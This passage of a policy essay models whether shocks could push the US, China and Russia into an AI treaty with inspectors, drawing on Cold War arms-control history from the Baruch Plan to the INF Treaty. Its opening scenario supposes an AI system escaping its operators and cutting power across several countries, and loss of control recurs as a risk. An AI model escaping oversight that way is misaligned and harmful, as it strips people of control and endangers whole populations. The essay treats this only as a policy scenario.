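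**Loss of control.** Suppose an AI system escapes its operators and shuts down the electricity in several countries for a week. If leaders then raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe without a treaty from 5 per cent to 15, the left side rises from 4 to 14 and the state signs. The decision changes when that estimate reaches 10 per cent. This assumes that the treaty would still cut the risk to 1 per cent. Leaders would doubt that if the escaped system was small enough to be legal under the treaty. If they put r′ at 8 per cent, the left side would be only 7 and the state would not sign.

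Even this shock wouldn't persuade Russia to join. In the earlier example, Russia's membership supplied 0.2 of the treaty's 4 units of safety, or 5 per cent. The same share of the 14 units after the shock is 0.7, but Russia would still lose 3 by signing. Fear alone would persuade Moscow only if it thought catastrophe at least 61 per cent likely without a treaty. Washington and Beijing could make up the missing 2.3, but if Russia's membership is worth only 0.7 to each of them, they would offer 1.4 between them.

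**A rival's leap ahead.** Suppose an American company builds a system far better than any Chinese one, and Beijing concludes that it cannot win. Its g falls from 5 to 1, which lowers the right side from 9 to 5. That would not change Beijing's position by itself, because the left side is only 4, but a little more fear would be enough. Raising r to 7 per cent lifts the left side to 6. However, Beijing might instead decide that it had to catch up whatever it took, in which case g would not fall.

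**A state's own leap.** Washington would see the same event as its own success. If its g rises from 5 to 10, its right side rises to 14 and it becomes less willing to sign. So a leap by either country tends to make that country less willing to sign and its rival more willing. This might not hold if the new system frightens the engineers who built it and their government listens to them. The leading country might also accept a treaty that froze its lead, though the country behind probably wouldn't.

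**Mass harm through misuse.** Suppose terrorists use an AI model to design a pathogen that kills a million people. Leaders everywhere would fear AI more, but copies of the model would already be in circulation, and a ban on large training runs would not recall them. If r rises to 15 per cent and r′ to 11, the left side stays at 4. Governments would instead want an agreement that kept dangerous models away from third parties. Kissinger and Allison point out that Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other states and to terrorists, even while racing each other. The United States and China could share a similar interest in AI, but it would lead them to inspect other countries more readily than each other.

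**A military near-miss.** Suppose software that watches for missile launches raises a false alarm, and an officer cancels the retaliation minutes before launch. The obvious remedies are a hotline and a rule that humans control nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led first to a hotline and a partial test ban, neither of which needed inspectors. A cap on training runs would remove little of this danger, so r and r′ would rise together. s might rise too, as armed forces became more protective of their secrets. Russia matters most in this case, because a false alarm in Moscow could kill as many people as one in Washington, but this is also the case where a treaty on training runs would help least.

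| Shock | Deciding state | Change from the baseline | Left side | Right side | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | United States or China | r rises to 15% | 14 | 9 | Yes |
| Loss of control | Russia | r rises to 15%, but only Russia's share counts | 0.7 | 3 | No |
| Rival's leap | The laggard | g falls to 1 | 4 | 5 | No, narrowly |
| Own leap | The leader | g rises to 10 | 4 | 14 | No |
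| Mass misuse | United States or China | r rises to 15%, r′ to 11% | 4 | 9 | No |
| Military near-miss | United States or China | r rises to 10%, r′ to 6%, s to 4 | 4 | 11 | No |

### What past disasters produced

People who ask how an AI disaster would affect diplomacy usually look at the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer, and recent epidemics. These cases are useful to compare because they are well documented and had different outcomes, but they are not a random sample.

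The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators tightened their rules, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency began sending safety teams to reactors in 1982, but only when the host government asked. No treaty resulted, because the harm stayed inside the United States, which could fix its own rules. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. Fukushima in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

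The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica made an international agreement urgent, but governments could sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because of years of earlier work. Chemists had warned in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and industry had resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme had a negotiating framework in place and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes that it could sell at a profit. The Reagan administration supported a strong treaty, although it disliked most regulation.

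COVID-19 killed far more people than the other disasters, between 15 million and 35 million by estimates of excess deaths, but led to less international action. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The World Health Organization adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and has no power to enforce it. Of all these disasters, COVID-19 gives the least reason to hope that a shock would open China to inspectors. Washington and Beijing blamed each other for the outbreak. In 2021, after one international team had visited Wuhan, China rejected the organization's plan for a second phase of investigation that would have included laboratory audits. The outbreak had given Beijing a new reason to keep inspectors out, because they might have found that China was responsible.

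In these cases, a binding agreement came soonest when the harm crossed borders, its cause was clear, a trusted international body already existed, a remedy was available, and no major power expected to lose much by accepting it. But there are too few cases and too many conditions to tell which conditions mattered, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcome is known. Also, none of the disasters involved a technology that rivals were racing to acquire for the power it would give them.

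AI would meet some of these conditions. A runaway system could easily do damage in several countries, and the MIRI draft offers a remedy of sorts. But AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and investigators might argue for months about whether the model, its operator or an intruder had caused the damage.

Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI fear that no warning shot will work, partly because people get used to things. Armed drones went from science fiction to ordinary war reporting in a few years, and no single moment alarmed the world. People also react to what disrupts their own lives. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing computers of an American fuel pipeline. They never touched the pipeline's controls,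 but the attack led to queues at petrol stations, and the White House got involved within days. And when people are frightened, they may want more AI. Governments would use it to find a vaccine after an AI-assisted epidemic, and to defend their networks after an AI-assisted cyberattack.

### Sputnik and the race that followed

A shock can also speed up a race. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and had passed a law to fund the training of more scientists. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", but satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. By then, the United States was well into a large missile build-up.

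Defenders of the shock argument can reply that Sputnik was a rival's advance, while they are hoping for an accident, which would frighten the country that built the system as well as its rival. Sputnik also helped arms control eventually, though it took 15 years. It flew over every country without serious protest, which made it easier for spy satellites to do the same, and those satellites made the missile limits of 1972 possible.

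In a small experiment, people who imagined being advised to launch a military strike gave higher estimates of the chances of US–China cooperation than people who did not. A researcher recruited 42 people from an online group for readers of a forum much concerned with AI risk, and asked them to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation over the next hundred years. About half first read a scenario in which they were the US president, China had an AI system that was rapidly improving itself, and their advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. On average, this group put the chance that the two countries would allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the other group. Its average estimates for the other three kinds of cooperation, including a joint pause in AI development, were also higher by six to nine points.

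The difference on inspections means very little. If individual answers varied by about 25 points, which would be ordinary for guesses of this kind, two groups of 21 would differ by 5 points or more about half the time by chance. A combined test of all four questions gave a p-value of 0.04, but the same people answered all four, so their answers are not independent evidence. The participants were also not officials, and they were estimating what governments might do over a century, not deciding whether to admit an inspector. Eight of the 21 people who read the scenario (38 per cent) said they would order the strike. That group is too small to generalise from, but the result suggests that fear of a rival's AI can lead to an attack as well as to a treaty.

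### Blame, delay and haste

An accident may also make a state fear its rival instead of the technology. If an American system caused the accident, Beijing might blame careless American engineers and raise its estimate of r from 5 to only 8 per cent. The left side would then be 7, and China would still refuse. Distrust also raises q. Even with r at 15 per cent, a state that put the chance of undetected cheating above 70 per cent, instead of at 20, would refuse, because the right side would exceed 14.

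Moscow is quick to suspect the United States of such motives. In October 2026, after President Trump had started saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov said that the change fitted a strategy of technological dominance, according to *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. A ministry that sees a change of wording as a bid for dominance would probably not trust Washington's account of what caused an accident. The best reply is that distrust also makes inspection more valuable, but this helps only if the distrustful state is willing to admit inspectors itself.

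A shock might also come too late, because the first serious loss of control could leave nobody to negotiate. If the accident is survivable, the fear it causes will fade. Suppose it adds 10 points to r and half of that increase disappears each year. After a year, r is 10 per cent, both sides of the inequality equal 9, and the state no longer has a reason to sign. The pandemic agreement took three times as long, and the inspection tools that an AI treaty needs are mostly still research projects. Advocates reply that they are writing drafts and developing tools now so that governments can act within months, as they did after Chernobyl.

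But governments in a hurry tend to leave out verification. None of the agreements that followed Chernobyl, the ozone hole or COVID-19 gives foreign inspectors a right to enter anyone's facilities. Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports its own production and consumption. States may leave out inspections by choice as well as for lack of time, because a shock raises r but doesn't lower s. For example, a state might put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent but have a lot to hide, so that its loss from inspection is 4 instead of 2. The treaty with inspectors leaves it 3 better off. If dropping the inspectors removes that loss and raises q from 0.2 to 0.5, and the treaty still reduces the danger as much, the state is 4 better off. It would sign either version but argue for the one without inspectors.

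One answer is to start with a weak treaty and strengthen it over time, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did by tightening its limits. An AI treaty could begin with a register of large chip clusters and add visits later. The risk is that the visits are never added, as has happened so far with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Whether it has to be a shock

The claim that *only* a shock would work is too strong. In 1959, without a disaster to prompt them, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity on the continent and lets observers from each side inspect the other's stations at any time. This was an easy case because nobody kept important secrets in Antarctica or was giving up a race they hoped to win, so s and g were both close to zero. Both are much higher for AI, but several modest changes could still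 lead a government to agree without one large one. Suppose China received chips worth 3 to it, which would lower its right side from 9 to 6. It would then sign if its estimate of r rose from 5 to 8 per cent, an increase that was too small to persuade it without the chips. A run of lesser incidents like those of 2026, or warnings from China's own scientists, might cause an increase of that size.

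## The Soviet refusal of inspectors, 1946 to 1963

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was a capability shock. Within a year, the United States proposed handing its atomic industry to an international body with its own inspectors. The Soviet Union started a crash programme to build a bomb and turned the proposal down. The two governments argued about inspectors for the next 17 years, and the only test ban they signed in that period did not require inspectors.

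### What Baruch offered

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members. President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on it. Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June, in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The plan was based on the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department.

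Oppenheimer's group thought that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb. They wanted an international authority to run the dangerous activities itself. Anyone else caught carrying out those activities would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed. The MIRI draft's ban on large commercial training runs rests on similar reasoning.

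Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so the Security Council would have to act quickly, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. The American negotiators had good reason to expect that the Soviet Union would be the member to use its veto.

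Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The authority's early tasks included a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits near the start, while the United States still had its bombs and most of its secrets. If the United States had then lost interest, it could have abandoned the process with little loss and kept what it had learned.

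The Americans put disarmament last because they had sent most of their soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. If America gave up its bombs first and the control system then failed, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. Truman told Baruch in July that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, finds that American officials gave a lot of thought to making the system effective and very little to making it acceptable to Moscow.

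### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the same steps in reverse order. Governments would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, governments would also have six months to pass laws punishing violations. A committee would then study how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone knew whether inspection would follow.

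Gromyko was cool towards inspection in general. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that only cooperation could guarantee control. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet side seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay by the historian David Holloway, describes the cables.

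The Soviet Union officially supported international inspection by the end of 1946, but it never accepted the kind that would have mattered most. In the talks that followed, it agreed to periodic visits to declared plants but opposed stationing inspectors in a country permanently. According to Wu, most of the commission's members complained that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored the search for hidden plants. If Beijing or Moscow endorses AI verification in principle, that will be weak evidence of what it would let inspectors do.

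At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued without much purpose until November 1949.

### Why Stalin refused

A state without the bomb had reason to reject this offer. The United States would keep its experience in making the weapons after they were abolished, so it could rearm faster than anyone else if the treaty broke down. The Soviet Union had also just lost a vote by a wide margin, and it could expect to lose others in an authority that decided without a veto. Russia would face a similar problem under the MIRI draft, which gives it no veto.

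Wu relays a suggestion that Moscow might have softened its stand on foreign inspectors if Washington had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, but nobody tested whether this form of compensation would work. Moscow also hinted at some flexibility in 1947, when it proposed that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators did not try to find out which cases it meant.

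Some historians doubt that Washington wanted a deal. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who used both American and Soviet archives, argue that the plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept (quoted in *The Nuclear Age*, Bischof's 2010 review of their book). Zaidi and Dafoe think that Oppenheimer's group sincerely believed in its plan, but that by mid-1946 both the administration and the Soviet side were negotiating only for propaganda.

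A fairer offer would probably have failed as well. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. So late a recollection may be unreliable, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. He had ordered the crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. On 25 December 1946, days before the commission voted, Soviet physicists started their first nuclear reactor, in Moscow. Under Baruch's plan, the reactor would have needed the authority's permission, and inspectors with freedom of movement might well have found it.

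Spies in the American and British projects supplied Stalin's scientists with designs, and prisoners did much of the building. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had usually predicted that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years, partly because he hoped to control the world's uranium. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years. The longer a government expects its lead to last, the less it will concede for a treaty, so Groves's mistake may have made the American position less flexible than it should have been. American officials who rely on chip controls to hold China back could also overestimate how long their lead will last.

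The United States learned of the Soviet test without an inspector, when its aircraft picked up radioactive dust within a few days. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The news led the United States to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. This second shock, like the first, sped up the arms race.

### Secrecy, weakness and Open Skies

After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet position became more flexible on paper. In May 1955 Moscow proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, to give warning of a surprise attack. Two months later, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower made a more ambitious proposal, which became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph their whole territory.

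Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said Eisenhower's proposal had some merit. But Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower over drinks afterwards that it was espionage, and this became the Soviet answer. The Soviet Union would also have gained less from the exchange, because anyone could already buy good maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, while much of the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners. Eisenhower later said he had expected a refusal.

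In memoirs dictated after he fell from power, Khrushchev explained that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and that this might have encouraged an attack. This fear is behind Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. American intelligence was predicting a Soviet fleet of hundreds of long-range bombers, and Khrushchev was happy to leave the error uncorrected. In 1956 Eisenhower began sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers.

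Later events suggest that this fear was reasonable. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American analysts to conclude that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach America. The following month, a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far ahead, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his missile strength. The photographs reassured Washington but made Moscow less secure. One of Khrushchev's motives for taking the large risk of putting missiles in Cuba in 1962 was to make up for the missiles he lacked at home.

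Beijing might fear the same from a count of its chips. Moscow has less of a bluff to protect in AI, because it is already widely known to be far behind.

### The quarrel over earthquakes

A ban on nuclear tests looked easier to verify than disarmament, because an explosion is hard to hide. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on how to monitor a ban. They proposed 160 to 170 land-based control posts around the world, each with a staff of about 30, and about ten ships. The posts would record sound waves and earth tremors, and collect radioactive dust. If the signals were unclear, inspectors would visit the site. Both governments accepted the experts' report as a basis for talks, and from November 1958 neither side tested for almost three years.

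Underground tests were difficult to identify because they release little or no dust, and at a distance their tremors can look like those of a small earthquake. The experts thought that their network could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but that between 20 and 100 earthquakes of that strength would remain in doubt each year. Then the Americans analysed their latest tests in Nevada and found that the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions.

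In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in the middle of a very large cavern would weaken its seismic signal by a factor of about 300, so a 30-kiloton test would look like one of 100 tons. Nobody could disprove that figure at the time, and opponents of a test ban used it. When the Americans tried the method in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the reduction was closer to 70. Digging such a cavern in secret would also have been a huge job.

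Soviet officials suspected that Washington was inventing scientific problems to get spies into the country. Their suspicions grew in May 1960, when they shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals two weeks before a summit where the leaders were to discuss the test ban. The summit collapsed. By then, the negotiators had accepted British prime minister Harold Macmillan's idea of a yearly quota of inspections and were arguing about the number.

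| Date | Inspections a year Moscow would accept | Inspections a year Washington wanted |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| May 1961 | 3 | 12 to 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | None, because the treaty left out underground tests |

Washington could lower the number of inspections it demanded partly because better instruments had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer suspicious earthquakes than American scientists had thought. To see what was still at stake in February 1963, suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occur in the Soviet Union each year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test site, three inspections have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have improved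 their odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but they would also have had to find a borehole in a large area of rough country.

The difference could matter to a government deciding whether to cheat, but Moscow treated even three inspections as a political concession that did nothing for security. Khrushchev told a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed the Americans had said this would be enough, and that they had then asked for eight. The American negotiator whom Moscow had in mind denied saying that three would be enough. Washington also wanted to settle how inspections would work, including how large an area each would cover, before discussing the number, while Moscow wanted the number settled first.

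There were also obstacles in Washington, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing and many senators thought that seven inspections were too few. By comparison, the MIRI draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year, in addition to routine ones.

### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles being installed in Cuba. For 13 days the two governments came close to war. President John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Few events could have done more to frighten the leaders who would have to sign a treaty.

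Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Both he and the United States accepted United Nations inspectors to confirm the withdrawal, but Fidel Castro would not admit them. American ships and aircraft instead watched from outside Cuba as Soviet freighters carried the missiles away, and the freighters' crews pulled back the tarpaulins so that the Americans could count 42 missiles on deck.

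The leaders did become more willing to deal with each other after the crisis. Their messages had taken hours to arrive during it, and in June 1963 they agreed on a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In December 1962, after a year of refusing any inspections, Khrushchev also renewed his July 1960 offer of two or three. He still would not accept more than three, and by July 1963 he had withdrawn the offer.

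In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished a treaty in only ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. It has no inspectors and no verification clause. Each party was to rely on its own aircraft, listening stations and satellites, now called national technical means. Moscow did not accept intrusive inspection of its nuclear forces until the late 1980s.

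The Cuban missile crisis probably helped persuade Khrushchev to accept the test ban, but historians cannot separate its effect from that of other causes. As with the ozone layer, a solution had already been proposed. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan had offered one without inspectors in 1961 and again in August 1962, but Khrushchev had rejected all three offers. Public anger about fallout in milk had also been building for years, the United States and the Soviet Union had just finished large series of tests, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which denounced the treaty.

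Even after a severe shock, Moscow chose a smaller agreement without inspectors over a wider one with them, and Washington was content to accept it. This does not show that a shock could never persuade Moscow to accept inspectors. The crisis made both leaders afraid of nuclear war, but a ban on underground tests would have done little to prevent one. Khrushchev might have found seven inspections more worthwhile if they had removed the danger that frightened him. An AI accident would be a better test of whether a shock can change a government's position if the treaty on offer would clearly prevent another accident.

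The drawback was that testing moved underground. Over the following decades, both countries carried out more tests than they had before the treaty and kept improving their weapons.

### AI limits that need no inspectors

The 1963 treaty worked because a nuclear explosion in the open air sends evidence across borders even if the government wants to hide it, whereas training an AI model leaves no such trace. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a state can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments on its own more easily than it can follow a rival's work on AI.

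The nearest equivalent would be a limit on the size of data centres. But the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, with about 10,000 H100s, could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, roughly 30 times the MIRI limit. A treaty that relied on satellites would have to permit much larger training runs than MIRI wants, and the permitted runs would grow as newer chips did more computation with the same power. Satellite images also cannot show what a data centre is computing, so the limit would have to apply to all data centres, including those that only served customers.

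A ban on releasing certain models to the public would be easier to check. If a Chinese company published a model that gave detailed help with making a pathogen, American scientists could download and test it, and Chinese scientists could do the same with an American model. They might disagree about how dangerous the answers were, but no one would have to visit a laboratory. The ban would not cover models that a government kept for its own use.

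Governments could also agree not to let AI systems attack other countries' power grids or hospitals. The victims would notice an attack but might not be able to prove who was responsible. Scientists can learn something about a nuclear bomb from its radioactive dust, but an attacker can hide the source of an AI attack by routing it through computers in other countries or using a copy of someone else's model. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would be even harder to check, because it concerns software and procedures inside the most secret military sites.

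China and Russia could probably accept any of these limits more readily than the MIRI draft, since they would not have to admit inspectors. But each limit would leave a gap, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty did by allowing underground tests. Developers could spread a training run over several sites below the permitted size, or keep a dangerous model secret instead of releasing it. The treaty was still worth having because it removed most of the fallout, which was itself harmful. Similarly, a ban on publishing dangerous models could reduce misuse, but it would do much less about loss of control, which could begin with a model that nobody outside the laboratory had seen.

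## The Soviet acceptance of inspectors, 1985 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. Less than three years later, he signed a treaty that stationed American inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory. The Chernobyl disaster, the worst nuclear accident in history, happened between those two events, so this period is probably the best test of whether a shock can persuade Moscow to accept inspection.

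| Date | Event | What Moscow accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 1985 | Gorbachev takes office | Nothing yet |
| 15 January 1986 | He proposes to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | On-site inspection in principle |
| 26 April 1986 | Chernobyl accident | |
| 9 July 1986 | American seismologists open a station near the Semipalatinsk test site | Private scientists with instruments |
| 19 September 1986 | Stockholm Document | Up to three inspections a year of military activities |
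| 26 September 1986 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Warning and help, but no inspection |
| 11–12 October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | Intrusive inspection of medium-range missiles in principle |
| Late March 1987 | New Soviet position on verification | Inspection "anytime, anywhere" |
| 8 December 1987 | INF Treaty | Inspections for 13 years and permanent monitors |
| 31 July 1991 | START | Inspection of long-range nuclear forces |

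### An offer that cost little

In the spring of 1985, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and a few military experts secretly began drafting a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons. They finished it by midsummer but held it back until after Gorbachev met President Reagan in Geneva that November. Savranskaya and Blanton reconstruct this history in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, mainly from memoirs and interviews, because the General Staff's archives are still closed.

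On 15 January 1986, Gorbachev announced a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. The superpowers would first halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and the other nuclear powers would then join in. He offered on-site inspection in addition to satellite monitoring, and said he was ready to discuss any further checks. In the Russian text, *Заявление Генерального секретаря ЦК КПСС М.С. Горбачева* (1986), he presented the proposals as a decision of the Soviet government and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

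The officers who wrote the plan thought the United States would almost certainly reject it. One Soviet general later recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Offering inspection carries no risk when the other side is sure to refuse the deal, and Washington had sometimes done the same. The January statement is therefore weaker evidence of Soviet willingness than it looks. Gorbachev seems to have taken the plan more seriously than the officers did. By adopting it, he also made it harder for his generals to oppose deep cuts later.

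Reagan liked the idea. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), a website on the Russian arsenal, quotes his secretary of state, George Shultz, recalling that Reagan asked why they should wait until the end of the century. But many of Reagan's officials and nearly all of America's allies objected, and his reply in February dealt only with medium-range missiles.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

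On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed unusually high radiation. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation, and gave a full account only in late August.

Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares past disasters with possible AI ones, attributes this speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff could assess reactors and draft treaties.

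Under the Convention on Early Notification, a state must promptly warn others of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, and say when and where it happened. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Under the Convention on Assistance, a state may ask for help, other states decide whether to provide it, and the requesting state directs the helpers on its own territory. Neither convention lets foreigners into a reactor uninvited. If the notification convention had been in force in April 1986, Moscow would have had a legal duty to warn Sweden, but Sweden would still have needed its own detectors to discover an accident that Moscow didn't report. The conventions are a precedent for a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not for a verification treaty.

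### Seismologists, soldiers and Reykjavik

A month after the accident, on 28 May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two sides would help each other place three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification need not stand in the way of a test ban. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, had obtained his government's approval.

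NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Its team reached Moscow on 4 July and opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* described the team's measurements as the first independent ones of this kind that Moscow had allowed on Soviet soil. Khrushchev's negotiators had spent years arguing about similar stations.

The experiment was less of a concession than it seemed, because Moscow had stopped testing the previous August and the Americans were monitoring an inactive test site. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if tests resumed. Thomas Cochran, who led the project for NRDC, suspected that officials did not want foreigners to measure Soviet explosions precisely.

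In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, the United States, Canada and nearly all the countries of Europe agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. A government that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse and had to let inspectors in within 36 hours, but it could keep them out of sensitive sites and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Khrushchev had offered the same annual number to settle the dispute over distinguishing earthquakes from nuclear tests.

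In October, Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik. They agreed to cut medium-range missiles to 100 warheads on each side, with none in Europe, and the Soviet side accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. But Gorbachev would sign only if Reagan also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. Reagan refused, so the summit ended without a treaty.

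### How Washington came to want fewer inspections

On 26 February 1987, the Politburo agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. A week later, the United States presented a draft treaty with extensive verification. In late March, Moscow said it would accept inspections anytime and anywhere. Savranskaya and Blanton call this a Soviet proposal in one passage and an American proposal that Moscow surprised everyone by accepting in another. Since the United States had demanded such inspections years earlier, Moscow was probably adopting an American idea and taking it further. On 14 April, Gorbachev offered Shultz a more thorough system than the Americans were prepared for, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

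In August, the United States cut back its demands for inspections. American officials told the press that Gorbachev had made this possible in July by agreeing to eliminate the missiles completely. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit of 100 warheads, because a single missile proves a violation. There were other reasons to want fewer inspections. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, says he is worried that the Soviets would use them to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty. European governments with American missiles on their soil also had doubts about inspections.

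One very intrusive American plan, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, had called for inspections at two hours' notice and for six teams of 100 inspectors to live in the other country, with access to any facility that might be making banned missiles. The magazine also reports that some Democratic senators were thinking of blocking the treaty, partly because of the inspections.

A week after the signing, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze explained the retreat in a speech, which is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said that only inspections anytime and anywhere, with no right of refusal, could offer any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had not hidden a missile, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was against American interests. He was not very worried about hidden missiles,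 because the Soviets could not test them, train crews or maintain bases without being seen. But a newspaper article in the same file reports a dispute inside the Pentagon over whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20s, its main medium-range missile, than the 650 it had declared.

When American officials faced a real prospect of Soviet inspectors, they began to share some of the fears they had dismissed as Soviet excuses. But Khrushchev had wanted to hide how weak his forces were, while Weinberger wanted to protect technology in which the United States was ahead.

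American companies might likewise object to an AI treaty like the MIRI draft if Beijing ever accepted one. They probably have the more valuable secrets, and the draft would put Chinese inspectors inside the buildings where they develop their models. Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles would not help much with AI, because a company or government can train and test a hidden model inside a single building.

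### How the inspections worked

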